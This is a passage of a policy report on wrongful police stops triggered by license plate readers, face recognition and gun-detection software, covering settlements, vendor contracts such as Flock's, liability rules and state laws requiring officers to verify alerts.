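|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | After 2014 | Reader got one digit wrong | $500,000 |
| Contra Costa County, California | After 2018 | Recovered rental car probably still listed as stolen | Nearly $50,000 |
| Atherton, California | 2023 | Reader confused letters on a dirty plate | $45,000 |
| Aurora, Colorado | 2024 | Right number, wrong state and vehicle | $1.9 million |
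| Seattle | 2024 | Officer acted on two near matches | $319,000 |
| North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina | 2024 | Reader flagged a Dodge Charger as a stolen Challenger | $250,000 |
| Detroit | 2025 | Police picked out a car by its model | $35,000 |
| Toledo, Ohio | 2025 | Reader took a 7 for a 2 | $35,000 |

The Toledo settlement amount is the least certain. Atlanta Black Star reported Brandon Upchurch's settlement before the amount was known. The city's lawyers asked the council to approve $35,000 on September 30, 2025, according to *Council hears equipment, subscription and grant requests for public safety* (2025). That source is a machine-written meeting summary and records no vote. Da Costa gives the same amount in *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*, so $35,000 is probably right.

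### Why the sums differ so much

Aurora paid more than fifty times as much as Toledo or Detroit, partly because five people were in Brittney Gilliam's car. If they shared the money equally, each received $380,000 before legal fees, not far from the $319,000 Seattle paid Anthony Sims. Aurora was also under unusual public pressure. Slevin reports that video of the girls lying face down caused outrage during a summer of protests over the killing of George Floyd, and that Aurora had already paid $15 million to the parents of Elijah McClain, who died after police put him in a neck hold.

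The stage a lawsuit has reached matters too. Denise Green and Sims settled after the Ninth Circuit ruled partly in their favour, while Upchurch settled less than six months after he sued. Atlanta Black Star's *‘I Don’t Believe My Car Is … Stolen’* attributes Sims' settlement to the court rulings on the drawn guns and the search of his trunk. Federal law also lets people who win civil-rights cases recover their lawyers' fees from the other side, so a city that keeps fighting after a ruling against it may owe far more than the damages.

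North Myrtle Beach is an exception to this pattern. The city agreed to pay La'Nisha Hemingway, an 18-year-old, about six months after officers held her at gunpoint during a stop, according to the Police Funding Database, which lists misconduct settlements.

The amount paid does not reliably reflect the harm to the driver. A police dog bit Upchurch, and he faced criminal charges for about four months, yet he received the same amount as Isoke Robinson in Detroit, who had no reported injury. Atlanta Black Star's *‘Wouldn’t Stop Crying’* reports that her driver's licence and work badge were in the car police impounded, so she struggled to get to her job. Toledo had some grounds to dispute the claim over the bite, because an internal investigation had cleared its officers over it.

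The kind of error does not explain much about the size of the payments either. Payments for misreads ranged from $35,000 to $500,000. Eight cases are too few to separate these influences, and the table leaves out drivers who received only an apology or nothing.

### The officer and the city

A driver who sues an officer must prove a constitutional violation and overcome qualified immunity, and even an officer who loses rarely pays. For her article *Police Indemnification* (2014), UCLA law professor Joanna Schwartz examined civil-rights payments in 44 large jurisdictions from 2006 to 2011. Officers contributed in about 0.4% of the cases and paid 0.02% of the money, a share that would come to about $64 of Seattle's settlement.

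Under a 2020 Colorado law, an officer can owe 5% of a judgment or settlement, up to $25,000, but only if the officer's own employer decides that the officer did not act in good faith. Slevin's account of the Aurora settlement does not mention a contribution from either officer.

Cities usually pay on behalf of their officers, so a driver can often avoid the harder task of proving that the city's own policy or training was at fault. This helps the driver, but it means a city can pay without anyone establishing whether its rules for checking alerts were at fault.

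Atherton's settlement with Jason Burkleo is typical in that no court decided who was right. By his account, officers followed him for several minutes without comparing his plate with the alert. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reports that the officers denied all his allegations and blamed any damages on his own "carelessness and negligence." Burkleo accepted $45,000 and promised never to sue the department over the stop again.

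### The agency that wrote the record

A driver can also sue the agency that entered a bad record or failed to remove it. A constitutional claim requires what courts call deliberate indifference, which is more than carelessness. The driver could show, for example, that the agency's leaders knew their staff left outdated records on the list and did nothing about it.

In 1982 Los Angeles police entered a robbery and murder warrant in NCIC under the name of Terry Dean Rogan, whose identity the suspect had been using. They left out the suspect's physical description. Over the next two years, police in Michigan and Oklahoma arrested Rogan four times, three of them at gunpoint, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg recounted in her dissent in *Arizona v. Evans*. In *Rogan v. City of Los Angeles* (1987), a federal judge held the city liable, largely because it had not trained its officers to protect innocent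 people when using NCIC.

Rogan's case was strong because the same record harmed him repeatedly. Most victims of a false plate alert are stopped only once, so they may struggle to show that the agency already knew about the problem. If Plymouth's police referred Jaguar Land Rover to the wrong agency about the 34 DTM entry, the county sheriff's department could argue that nobody had told it about the mistake before the second stop, in Nebraska.

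A similar claim may follow in Milwaukee, where police admitted failing to remove the alert on Amber Newell's car. LEX 18's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026) reports that she lost two jobs because of the stop in Brookfield. She had hired a lawyer by late August, but the report mentions no lawsuit or payment. The Brookfield officers' complaints about uncleared alerts may help show a pattern.

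Newell could instead claim negligence under state law, which would not require her to prove deliberate indifference. But Wisconsin caps such claims against local governments at $50,000 per person and gives those governments immunity for many decisions that involve judgment. A federal civil-rights claim has no such cap.

Drivers who know which officers pointed guns at them may still need to sue to find out who forgot to delete the record that led to the stop. Brian Hofer, for example, sued without knowing who had left his car on the list.

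### The federal government

The FBI runs NCIC, but none of the documented payments came from the federal government. The Privacy Act offers drivers little help because NCIC is exempt from the Act's accuracy rule. The main alternative is the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for a federal employee's negligence if a private person would be liable for the same conduct under state law.

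The first obstacle is that most NCIC records come from local and state staff, who are not federal employees. A driver would therefore have to blame the FBI's own conduct, such as its decision to let the computer accept a five-character plate number when New Jersey had issued a seven-character one. The government would then probably rely on an exception for decisions that involve policy judgment. Deciding how strictly to screen records from thousands of agencies seems to involve that kind of judgment, because each new check might also reject valid entries.

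A driver whom federal agents stopped by mistake would have a better chance. FBI agents raided the wrong house in Atlanta in 2017, and in *Martin v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court revived the family's claim and told the lower court to reconsider whether the policy exception applied. But that dispute is about what agents did at the scene, so it would not help much with a claim about how the FBI designed a database.

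### What Flock promises its customers

Under Flock Safety's contracts, a city that pays a driver after the company's software misreads a plate has little chance of recovering the money from the company. The contract Flock signed with the police in Bellevue, Kentucky, in December 2025 is probably close to its standard form, since a Texas contract (Collin County, 2025) opens with the same wording.

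In the Bellevue contract, Flock agrees to make reasonable efforts to minimise errors. It does not guarantee an error-free service, and it gives no accuracy figure. The rest of the terms limit what the city could claim after a false alert:

- Flock accepts no liability for "incomplete, corrupt, or inaccurate data."
- Any other liability cannot exceed the fees for the previous twelve months.
- Each side answers for the wrongful acts of its own employees.
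- If equipment is defective, Flock will try to repair or replace it, and the city has no other remedy for the defect.

Bellevue pays Flock $21,600 a year, about 1% of what Aurora paid Gilliam's family. The limits on liability don't apply if Flock commits gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but a single misread would be very unlikely to count as either. Flock also promises to cover the city's costs, again up to a year's fees, if its installation work injures someone, but this promise doesn't cover injuries by police after a false alert.

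These terms bind Bellevue but not drivers, who never signed them. A driver can still sue Flock, but must persuade a court that the company owed a duty to people whose plates it reads and that its error caused the harm, rather than the officer's decision.

The main terms of the contract do not require officers to compare a plate with an alert before a stop. Flock tells users to do so in its published policy, but that policy is not among the documents the contract defines as part of the agreement. A department that ignored the policy would therefore not break the contract by that act itself, although it must still obey the law.

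Flock keeps some control over accuracy. Under the Bellevue contract, it can veto a camera location where its equipment would not work well. If Roseville's contract has the same clause, Flock's complaint that the city placed the cameras too high and too far from traffic is somewhat weaker.

In August 2026 Flock revised its standard online terms, which do not change contracts that customers have already negotiated. *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026), Flock's own summary of the main revisions, mentions no new commitment on the accuracy of alerts. Flock may now suspend a customer when it reasonably suspects that someone has used the service to violate another person's legal rights. That could arguably cover a department that keeps making unlawful stops on unchecked alerts. Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, gives no sign that the company would use the power this way, and it has a financial reason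 not to suspend customers.

### The loaned cameras in Los Angeles

Los Angeles accepted 50 Flock cameras on loan after the Pacific Palisades fire of January 2025. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, the agreement makes the city and its users responsible for all acts and omissions involving the captured data. It has no provision for data breaches or other liability that Flock causes. The space for the city attorney's approval is unsigned in the copy that the police gave the inspector general.

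This agreement is bad for the city, but having no terms on Flock's liability may be less harmful than having Bellevue's detailed exclusions. The city can at least argue that ordinary negligence law determines who pays for Flock's mistakes, whereas Bellevue has already agreed not to hold Flock responsible for inaccurate data.

The inspector general recommended formal contracts with every plate-reader vendor, with enforceable rules on security, privacy, access, retention and auditing. He did not list accuracy or the cost of wrongful stops, though he warned that inaccurate records could create "substantial legal and financial liability concerns." A promise of accurate reads would not have helped with the 161 cars that turned out not to be stolen.

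### Chrisanna Elser's lawsuit

A Colorado case may help show whether a driver can hold Flock liable. On September 27, 2025, Sergeant Jamie Milliman of the Columbine Valley police went to Chrisanna Elser's home and accused her of stealing a $25 package from a porch in neighbouring Bow Mar. Cameras had recorded her truck driving through the town around the time of the theft, and he said he had tracked it for a month. ABC News' *Woman sues Flock, officer after cameras used in alleged mistaken theft charge* (2026) describes video in which he told her, "I wouldn't come here if I weren't 100% sure."

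Elser offered Milliman footage from her truck and location data from her phone. He refused to look and gave her a criminal summons. She later worked out that she had been at a tailor's, having a gown fitted. According to her lawsuit, doorbell video of the thief shows a woman who does not look like her and ran away on foot. The summons was void by October 15.

On October 5, 2026, Elser sued Flock, both towns, Milliman and his police chief in federal court. Her claims include negligence, invasion of privacy and unlawful search. When ABC News reported on the case two days later, no court had ruled on whether Flock owed her anything.

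The negligence claim against Flock looks difficult. Elser agrees that she drove through Bow Mar, so the camera seems to have recorded her truck accurately. Milliman made the serious mistake when he treated a truck near the scene as proof of who took the package. Flock can argue that it supplied a true photograph and he misused it. Elser would have to show that the company should have foreseen this kind of misuse and done more to prevent it.

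Her privacy claim could succeed even if every sighting was correct, because a month of tracking may be intrusive in itself. Winning it might therefore not help someone like Upchurch, who complains that the camera was wrong. His case would better test a vendor's duty to read plates accurately, but there too Flock could blame an officer who had not compared the plates.

### Hertz and false theft reports

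A person or company that reports a car stolen can also be liable for what follows. The law gives them some protection, since people might not call the police if every mistake could lead to a lawsuit. In California, for example, a driver who sues must show that whoever made the report knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The rules vary by state, but a single careless report is often not enough to win a lawsuit.

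Some Hertz customers said the company had reported their cars stolen during the rental, sometimes because it had lost track of a payment or an extension. Others said it had rented out cars without withdrawing earlier theft reports, which is close to Langley's example. Some customers spent time in jail. In December 2022 Hertz announced that it would pay about $168 million to settle 364 claims, more than 95% of those then pending over its theft reports.

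That is more than fifty times the total in the table, though the average of roughly $460,000 per claim is within the range that cities have paid. The claims were about false arrests in general, not only those that followed a camera alert. Unlike police, a private company usually cannot claim qualified immunity, and state caps on claims against local governments do not protect it. It was also harder for Hertz to present each arrest as an isolated mistake because hundreds of customers told similar stories.

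Hertz may not have borne the full cost of the settlement, since it said it expected to recover a meaningful part from its insurers. There appears to be no public count of its false reports before and after the settlement, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they became less common.

### After the payments

There is no good evidence that any of these payments reduced mistaken stops. To find out, a city would need to count such stops before and after it paid, and none of the eight local governments is known to have published those figures.

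Discipline has been light. The suspension in Aurora and the reprimand in Toledo both came before the settlements, and both Aurora officers still worked for the department when the city settled three years after the stop. Toledo already required its officers to compare plates, so another written rule would not have fixed the problem.

Toledo's council has since acted, but not clearly because of Upchurch. In September 2026 it approved a review of police use of the cameras, according to The Blade's *Toledo council approves audit of Flock camera use* (2026). In November it deadlocked over the cameras' future, The Blade reported. On December 1, The Blade's *Toledo council legislates broader data privacy rules amid Flock debate* (2026) reported new privacy rules, which would not in themselves make an officer read a plate. By then many cities were arguing about Flock's data, whether or not they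 had paid an injured driver.

Joshua Gatto, one of the three Atherton officers whom Burkleo sued, was later sued over the arrest of a high school student. The Almanac does not connect that arrest to a plate reader, and the later lawsuit is not proof of misconduct. It does show that the town had not dismissed him over the earlier case.

Research on police lawsuits in general suggests why payments may change little. In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010), Schwartz found that many departments did not collect or study information from lawsuits against them. Her later article *How Governments Pay* (2016) found that many cities pay from general funds, so the payments do not reduce the police budget. Toledo's settlement was small in any case. At the same council meeting, its police asked for up to $81,000 to buy 16 radios.

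Insurers may have more influence over small towns. John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) that insurers sometimes press departments to change their policies and training, because the insurers will have to pay for the next mistake. A large city that pays its own claims has no insurer pressing it to change.

The city as a whole would still save money by checking alerts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in ten stops after an alert involves a car that is not wanted, and that one in a hundred of those mistaken stops costs the city $150,000. Each unchecked stop then costs an average of $150. A three-minute check by a dispatcher paid $40 an hour costs $2. Even if the check caught only half of the errors, it would save the city $75 per stop. But the officer who skips the check saves the three minutes, while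 another department pays the bill years later.

Court rulings have a better record than settlements of changing police practice. Los Angeles and Sacramento changed their instructions on high-risk stops within weeks of *Chinaryan*, before a new jury had decided whether anyone owed Hasmik Chinaryan money. Both were reacting to a published decision that applied to them. A city that settles early avoids such a decision, and other departments may never hear about the case.

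## Whether the same failures appear in more capable systems

An officer who doubts a plate alert can usually check it by reading the plate. Police also act on software whose output is a judgement: that a car resembles one used in a crime, that a hand is holding a gun, that a bang was a shot, or that a face belongs to a suspect. Often nothing at the scene clearly confirms or refutes such a judgement. The documented failures are much like those with plate alerts, but the mistakes have often taken longer to discover.

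### Any red Alfa Romeo

On November 26, 2025, San Diego police answered a call about an attempted carjacking. Ten minutes later they tried to stop a red Alfa Romeo, but the driver fled at up to 100 miles per hour and nobody got the plate. The Times of San Diego, which obtained the police reports, found that a Flock camera photographed another red Alfa Romeo in Old Town, five miles away, 23 seconds after the attempted stop. A car would have to travel at almost 800 miles per hour to cover that distance in 23 seconds, though it could have done so in the ten minutes between the call and the attempted stop.

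A detective wrote that he recognised the car in the photograph by its red paint and black tinted windows, a description that would fit any red Alfa Romeo with tinted windows. Officers found the car in Old Town and arrested its owner, Ariel Beltran, and two friends, including Hugo Parra. They then brought the victim to look at the men. The victim had described a man in a grey hoodie, and Parra's was white, but he picked out Parra because of "the jacket and the beard. The skin color," according to the police report. Officers searched the car and found no weapon.

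By then police had a camera hit, a detective's recognition and an eyewitness, but all three depended on the resemblance between two cars. The detective was judging the camera's photograph, and the victim saw Parra only because of it.

Beltran posted bail the next day. Parra could not afford bail and stayed in jail until mid-December, according to 10News' *Two men sue the City of San Diego over alleged wrongful arrest* (2026). That is about three weeks, less than the "nearly a month" in other accounts. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and the men sued the city and nine officers named in the City of San Diego's *Litigation Log* (2026). The men say that searching for Beltran's own plate in the camera network that produced the false lead would have shown him driving straight from an apartment complex to the cigar lounge where police arrested them.

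The software may have made no error in Isoke Robinson's case. After a drive-by shooting in Detroit in September 2023, witnesses described a white Dodge Charger but could not give any part of its plate number. Jalopnik's *Police Wrongly Arrest Woman Using License Plate Scanner Data* cites deposition testimony that police took the plates one license plate reader had recorded around that time and picked out those belonging to white Chargers. Atlanta Black Star reports that the reader was two miles from the shooting but only two blocks from Robinson's home. It was therefore likely to record her car on any day she drove.

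At least ten officers went to Robinson's home that night. Witnesses had said that only one fog light worked on the shooter's car, but the detective in charge later testified that nobody tested the fog lights on Robinson's Charger in the three weeks police kept it. The man later convicted had no known connection to her. An internal investigation found that officers had "improperly identified" her car, according to Ban the Cams' *Detroit to pay $35K after license plate error prompts wrongful detainment* (2025).

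Checking the fog lights would probably have spared her, but it would not have identified the shooter. As an invented example, suppose a city has 300 white Chargers, including the shooter's, and one car in twenty has a broken fog light. The check would cut the list to about 16 cars, 15 of them unconnected to the shooting. Police can tell whether a plate matches the record by reading it, but checking cars against a description usually only narrows the list.

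The Institute for Justice list suggests that this difference affects how long people are held. Besides Parra, it includes people who spent 30 days in jail in Atlanta, 13 in Volusia County, Florida, and 12 in Port Canaveral, Florida, after police linked the wrong car or person to a crime. Drivers stopped over a false stolen-car alert have usually been released much sooner, once somebody read the plate or phoned the agency behind the record, whereas officers can't tell just by looking at a red Alfa Romeo that it isn't the one involved in a crime.

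A short stop can do more harm than a long detention. Hargrove and Balc (2026) report in *'No warning'* that 19-year-old Jorge Luis Soto is suing the city of San Diego, alleging that an officer shot him after a plate alert identified the car he was riding in as stolen.

### The alert that three people cancelled

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for objects that look like guns. At 7.04 p.m. on October 20, 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a student outside Kenwood High School who had been eating a bag of crisps.

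Three people reviewed the alert and cancelled it within about two minutes, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). They were the school system's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers, and a school safety facilitator with the county police. Under the district's procedure, only its safety office passes an alert to police, and only after validating it. Other staff receive alerts for information.

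The principal, one of those other staff, reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7.17, eleven minutes after the cancellation. The school's officer called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon." Allen told The Baltimore Banner that several officers pointed guns at him and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed and searched him, and found the crisp packet.

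Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the principal had missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, the principal opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal may therefore have missed the cancellation because they were trying to check the alert. They noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and talking to police.

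Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Each could set off a response without knowing what the reviewers had decided, so having more recipients did not make the system safer in this case. The message also became more certain as people passed it on. Software had flagged a possible gun, but police went to look for a person with a weapon. In Taylor's simulator experiment, a similar change in what officers heard made them much more likely to shoot.

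The company and the district said the technology had worked as intended. That is a defensible description of the software and the reviewers, who caught the false alarm quickly, but a poor description of the whole arrangement, because the officers at the scene did not have the correct information that someone else had. The same was true in Brookfield, where police acted on a homicide alert that Milwaukee should have removed.

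The investigation did not settle what the software had reacted to, whereas a plate reader's mistake, such as confusing a 7 with a 2, is easy to identify. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. The inspector general said the perceived threat came from the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen saw the image and did not think it looked like a gun.

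The inspector general found no bias in the software, which assesses objects and does not consider race. But that finding does not resolve whether the principal would have called the police if Allen, who is Black, and the teammates sitting with him had been white, a question Allen's grandfather raised.

### A noise that has already stopped

Gunshot detection gives officers even less to examine. ShotSpotter, the best-known system, uses microphones on buildings and poles. Its software locates a bang by comparing when it reached each microphone, then classifies the sound. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording before police receive an alert.

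New York City's comptroller published an audit of the system in June 2024. In the months the auditors sampled from 2022 and 2023, police confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts. Chicago's inspector general had reported in 2021 that officers there found evidence of a gun-related crime after about 9% of alerts.

The company has claimed 97% accuracy. Much of the gap between this figure and the audits' comes from how each side treats an alert when police find no evidence of gunfire. The company relies on customers to report errors, the same weakness as in Langley's count of questioned alerts. The audits count only shootings that police could confirm, even though a gunman may leave no casings and no witness may come forward. The true rate is probably between these figures, but nobody can say where, because the sound is over before police arrive.

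This also makes it hard for officers to learn from experience. A dispatcher in Roseville who compares a plate with a photograph finds out at once whether the software was right, but an officer who finds an empty street doesn't know whether he has answered a false alarm or missed a shooting. Officers also arrive expecting a gun. In January 2024, a Chicago officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert fired at an unarmed boy who had been setting off fireworks, but did not hit him.

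### Faces that look alike to people too

When software misreads a 7 on a license plate as a 2, a person who looks at the plate will still see a 7. Face recognition errors are harder to catch by looking, because the software searches a database for the faces most like the one in a picture. An innocent person it returns will probably look like the culprit to a detective too, so the detective's comparison is weak confirmation of the match.

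Larger databases add to the problem. Suppose software wrongly matches one stranger in a million, and police search ten million photographs. They should expect about ten innocent lookalikes, even if the culprit's photograph isn't in the database. A more accurate program would return fewer, but those might be harder for a person to rule out.

In many investigations, police then show a witness the match among photographs of other people. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, explain that this often goes wrong because the software has chosen one face for its resemblance to the suspect, while the others usually look less like him. They attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups. Parra's identification had a similar flaw, although the software had matched his friend's car, not his face.

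Robert Williams was the first person publicly reported to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false face match. Detroit police were investigating a 2018 theft of watches from a shop and had a blurry still from its security video. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a search by the state police returned the photograph from Williams's expired driving licence. Officers arrested him in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours.

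Newer cases have led to much longer detentions, and in several of them some basic checking would have raised serious doubts.

| Person arrested | Where and when | Evidence against the match | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, June 2021, on Maryland warrants | Social media posts placed her in Oklahoma | Six months |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, August 2024 | Lived five hours from the scene | One night |
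| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Kentucky case, 2024 | Was not at the bank at the time | Not reported |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, July 2025, on a North Dakota warrant | Lived far from Fargo, where police sought her | About six months |

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The ACLU knew of 14 wrongful arrests when Yu and Wessler wrote, and by June 2026 ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* put the number at 15. Yu and Wessler's list omits Osorio, so it was already incomplete. Their list and the Institute for Justice's can show how mistakes happen, but not how often.

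Kimberlee Williams' case shows how a face recognition match can come to look like an identification by a person. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, so they did not know there was a face match to question.

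In Dillon's case, police had a second system that could have helped him. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that face recognition wrongly identified him as a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. According to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, officers searched a plate-reader database and found no sign of his car near the restaurant, but left that out of their warrant application. They also left out that the suspect was a regular there. The plate search alone was modest evidence, because cameras miss many journeys and a suspect can borrow a car. But Dillon also lived five hours away, and the two facts together were a good reason to keep investigating.

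### Detroit's rules and a ruling in Kentucky

Detroit settled with Robert Williams in June 2024. It agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its use of face recognition, as White (2024) reported for the Associated Press. MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* sets out the main terms:

- Officers may not arrest anyone on the strength of a face match alone.
- They may not hold a lineup based on a match unless other reliable evidence links the person to the crime.
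- The department must train officers in the technology's risks.
- It must audit every case since 2017 in which officers used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Yu and Wessler add that officers can no longer ask for a warrant based only on a match followed by a photo lineup. Indiana has put a similar protection into law.

The rule on lineups is the most valuable because it applies before the match can influence a witness. A ban on arrests based on a match alone is easy to satisfy if the detective only needs a witness who identifies the same person. Many police departments already had policies that classified a match as a lead, but those policies did not prevent the arrests on the ACLU's list.

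There is not yet much evidence that Detroit's rules have worked. Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests there between July 2019 and February 2023, and none since the settlement. But at the earlier rate, a gap that long would occur by chance about a third of the time, and cases can take years to become public. The rules also cover only face recognition, not a detective's search of plate-reader records for white Chargers, so they would not have protected Robinson.

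Courts elsewhere have begun to set limits. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit continue against the detective who identified him as a suspect in a cheque fraud. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He refused the detective qualified immunity at this stage. Osorio alleges in his complaint that, under the department's own policy, a match was only a lead. The detective denies wrongdoing.

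That ruling is about an arrest, which requires probable cause. It does not decide whether a match alone could justify a brief stop, which is the question that matters most when officers act on a live alert. Reno, Nevada's liability for another arrest linked to face recognition may depend on how the city trained its officers (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*).

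### From a search to a live alert

Most of the wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States followed a search by an investigator, who had days to look for contrary evidence. Live face recognition works more like a license plate reader. Cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist and alert nearby officers, who have seconds to decide whether to approach.

London's Metropolitan Police already use face recognition cameras, which wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024. By his account, officers held him for about 20 minutes and released him after he gave them a copy of his passport. Most British officers do not carry guns, so a false match is less likely to lead to an armed stop there than in the United States. Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026) lists two further steps in Britain, a pilot of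 face recognition on the phones of 100 London officers and planned live cameras in Liverpool.

American vendors have also moved from single alerts to combined systems. Flock sells Nova, a platform that combines plate-reader data with other records. 404 Media reported in 2025 that the company wanted Nova to let police go from a plate to a person, and then to that person's associates. The Times of San Diego reports that San Diego police signed a contract to pilot Nova in December 2025. The contract described cameras that could capture audio and video and retrieve data from connected devices. But the department said it did not plan to use the platform, so a signed contract is weak evidence of what officers use.

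Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018, often ahead of patrol cars. Flock has marketed drones that can launch in response to a license plate alert or a suspected gunshot.

| System | How far it has got | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle search by make and colour | In use | Decides which result to pursue |
| Live face recognition | In use in London, planned in Liverpool | Compares the faces and decides whether to approach |
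| Face recognition on phones | Pilot in London | Chooses whom to scan and judges the result |
| Nova in San Diego | Pilot contract signed, no plan to use it | Would decide which leads to follow |
| Drones sent to emergency calls | In use in Chula Vista and elsewhere | Flies or supervises the drone and interprets the video |
| Drones launched by an alert | On sale | Supervises the flight and decides whether to send officers |

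In each of these systems, a person still makes the last decision before police detain anyone. The systems differ in how much the software has already determined by then, including where to look, whom to look at and how urgent the matter seems.

A drone can give that person better information. Chula Vista police describe a call about a man waving a gun outside a taco shop, in which the drone operator saw that he was holding a cigarette lighter and told the officers on their way. But police flew a drone over Joel Feder in Plymouth and still carried out the stop. They already had a legible photograph of his plate, so another picture was of little use until somebody compared the plate with the record.

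### Fewer misreads and more alerts

Better software could make many of the comparisons that officers have skipped. A model that can interpret photographs could detect the state on Shauna Ashmon's plate or the extra characters on Feder's, and it would do this for every alert, including those at the end of a long shift. It could also read a dirty or distant plate more accurately than Roseville's cameras did.

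Some of the most useful checks don't need advanced AI. Banks look for card payments that would put a customer in two distant places at once, and a short program could check sightings of a car the same way. It would have shown the detective in San Diego that the Alfa Romeo in Old Town could not be the one that had just fled.

Better models would not correct outdated records. A model could not tell from a picture that a customer had returned a rental car, though it could point out that the theft report was old or, if police allowed it, call the rental company.

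Police are also likely to use better software to look for more things, and even rare errors add up across a large network. Baltimore County's schools have 9,500 cameras, according to the inspector general. If each produced only one false gun alert every five years, staff would still review about five a day. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to police. Staff who cancel nearly every alert may cancel one for a real gun. If staff see few errors, they may instead trust the software too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

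Tools that combine databases raise a subtler problem, because records that agree may all repeat one mistake. Suppose a search covers a thousand people, one of whom is the culprit, and a clue is a hundred times likelier to point to the culprit than to any given innocent person. If one such clue points to someone, the chance that this person is the culprit is about 9%. A second, equally strong and independent clue raises it to about 91%, but if the second clue is only a copy of the first, the chance stays at 9%.

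Police files in three Maryland counties named Kimberlee Williams as a suspect, but every entry went back to one face search. An automated tool searching all three sets would have found her in each and might have ranked her higher for it. The same software could help if it traced each clue to its origin and showed the officer that they all came from one search. Tracing clues this way matters more to the people a product flags than the ability to search another database.

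Defendants may also have trouble getting evidence that would clear them. In a complaint filed in California, a man facing murder charges accuses Flock and two law enforcement officials of withholding relevant camera data from the court, according to Mealey's *Defendant In Murder Case Says Law Enforcement Unfairly Using Flock Surveillance* (2026). These are only his allegations. Parra's lawyer could argue from the time and place of a single photograph, but a person whom software picked out from several databases would need to know which records it searched, which it relied on and what it left out.

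An officer would need the same information to check the lead before acting. Checking a plate alert takes seconds and perhaps a phone call, but checking a lead built from a face match, a dozen sightings and an old police report could take most of a day. The main reason to buy the tool is to save that work.

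## What verification, logging and override rules would have to contain

Checking an alert takes work that the software is supposed to save, so officers will often skip the check unless they are required to do it. Virginia, Washington, Oregon and New Hampshire require it by law. Small differences in the wording of those laws determine which mistaken stops they could prevent.

### Four states that require a check

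Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, an alert "does not, by itself, constitute reasonable suspicion." Before a stop, an officer must either find an independent reason for suspicion or confirm that the vehicle's "license plate or identifying characteristics" match the database entry.

The "or" in that phrase weakens Virginia's standard. In Aurora, the number on Brittney Gilliam's plate did match the entry, so officers could arguably have met the standard without noticing that the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle. Changing "or" to "and" would require officers to check the vehicle as well as the plate.

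The Virginia State Police (2025) apply the law through a policy that calls for "an independent comparison" of the alert and the hot-list notification. Read literally, that means comparing two pieces of text that the software has already matched, so a trooper who does only this has checked nothing. In Plymouth, both would have read 34DTM. The policy also tells troopers to match the vehicle itself to the database, and it encourages but does not require them to verify the alert by radio.

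The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) has been in force since March 30, 2026. An officer without independent suspicion must confirm that the plate on the vehicle "matches the image of the license plate" on the reader's screen, and then confirm "by other means" that the number is in an approved database.

The first step confirms only that the officer has found the car in the photograph. Denise Green's plate would have matched a clear photograph of it no matter how badly the software misread the number. The second step catches a misread only if the officer enters the number on the car, and nobody did that before Green was stopped. Washington could fix this by requiring officers to enter the number from the vehicle, not the alert.

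The New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* contains nearly the same two steps and adds a better one: the officer compares the listed plate with the photograph before querying NCIC. In Plymouth, that comparison would have shown a five-character plate number beside a seven-character one. However, officers need only "attempt" the comparison, and the law will be repealed on January 1, 2027, unless legislators extend it.

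Oregon has the best visual-check requirement. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026), an officer or another authorised user "shall visually confirm" that the plate number, the issuing state and other vehicle characteristics match the alert. The governor signed the bill on March 31, and it took effect immediately (Nanguneri, 2026, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*). This requirement would have covered the mistakes in Aurora and in Richland County, South Carolina, where the plate numbers matched but the states did not.

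Thieves sometimes put a stolen car's plate on a different vehicle, and under Oregon's rule the alert alone would not justify stopping that vehicle. This drawback is probably small, because an officer who has read the plate correctly and sees that it belongs to another car may have an independent reason for suspicion.

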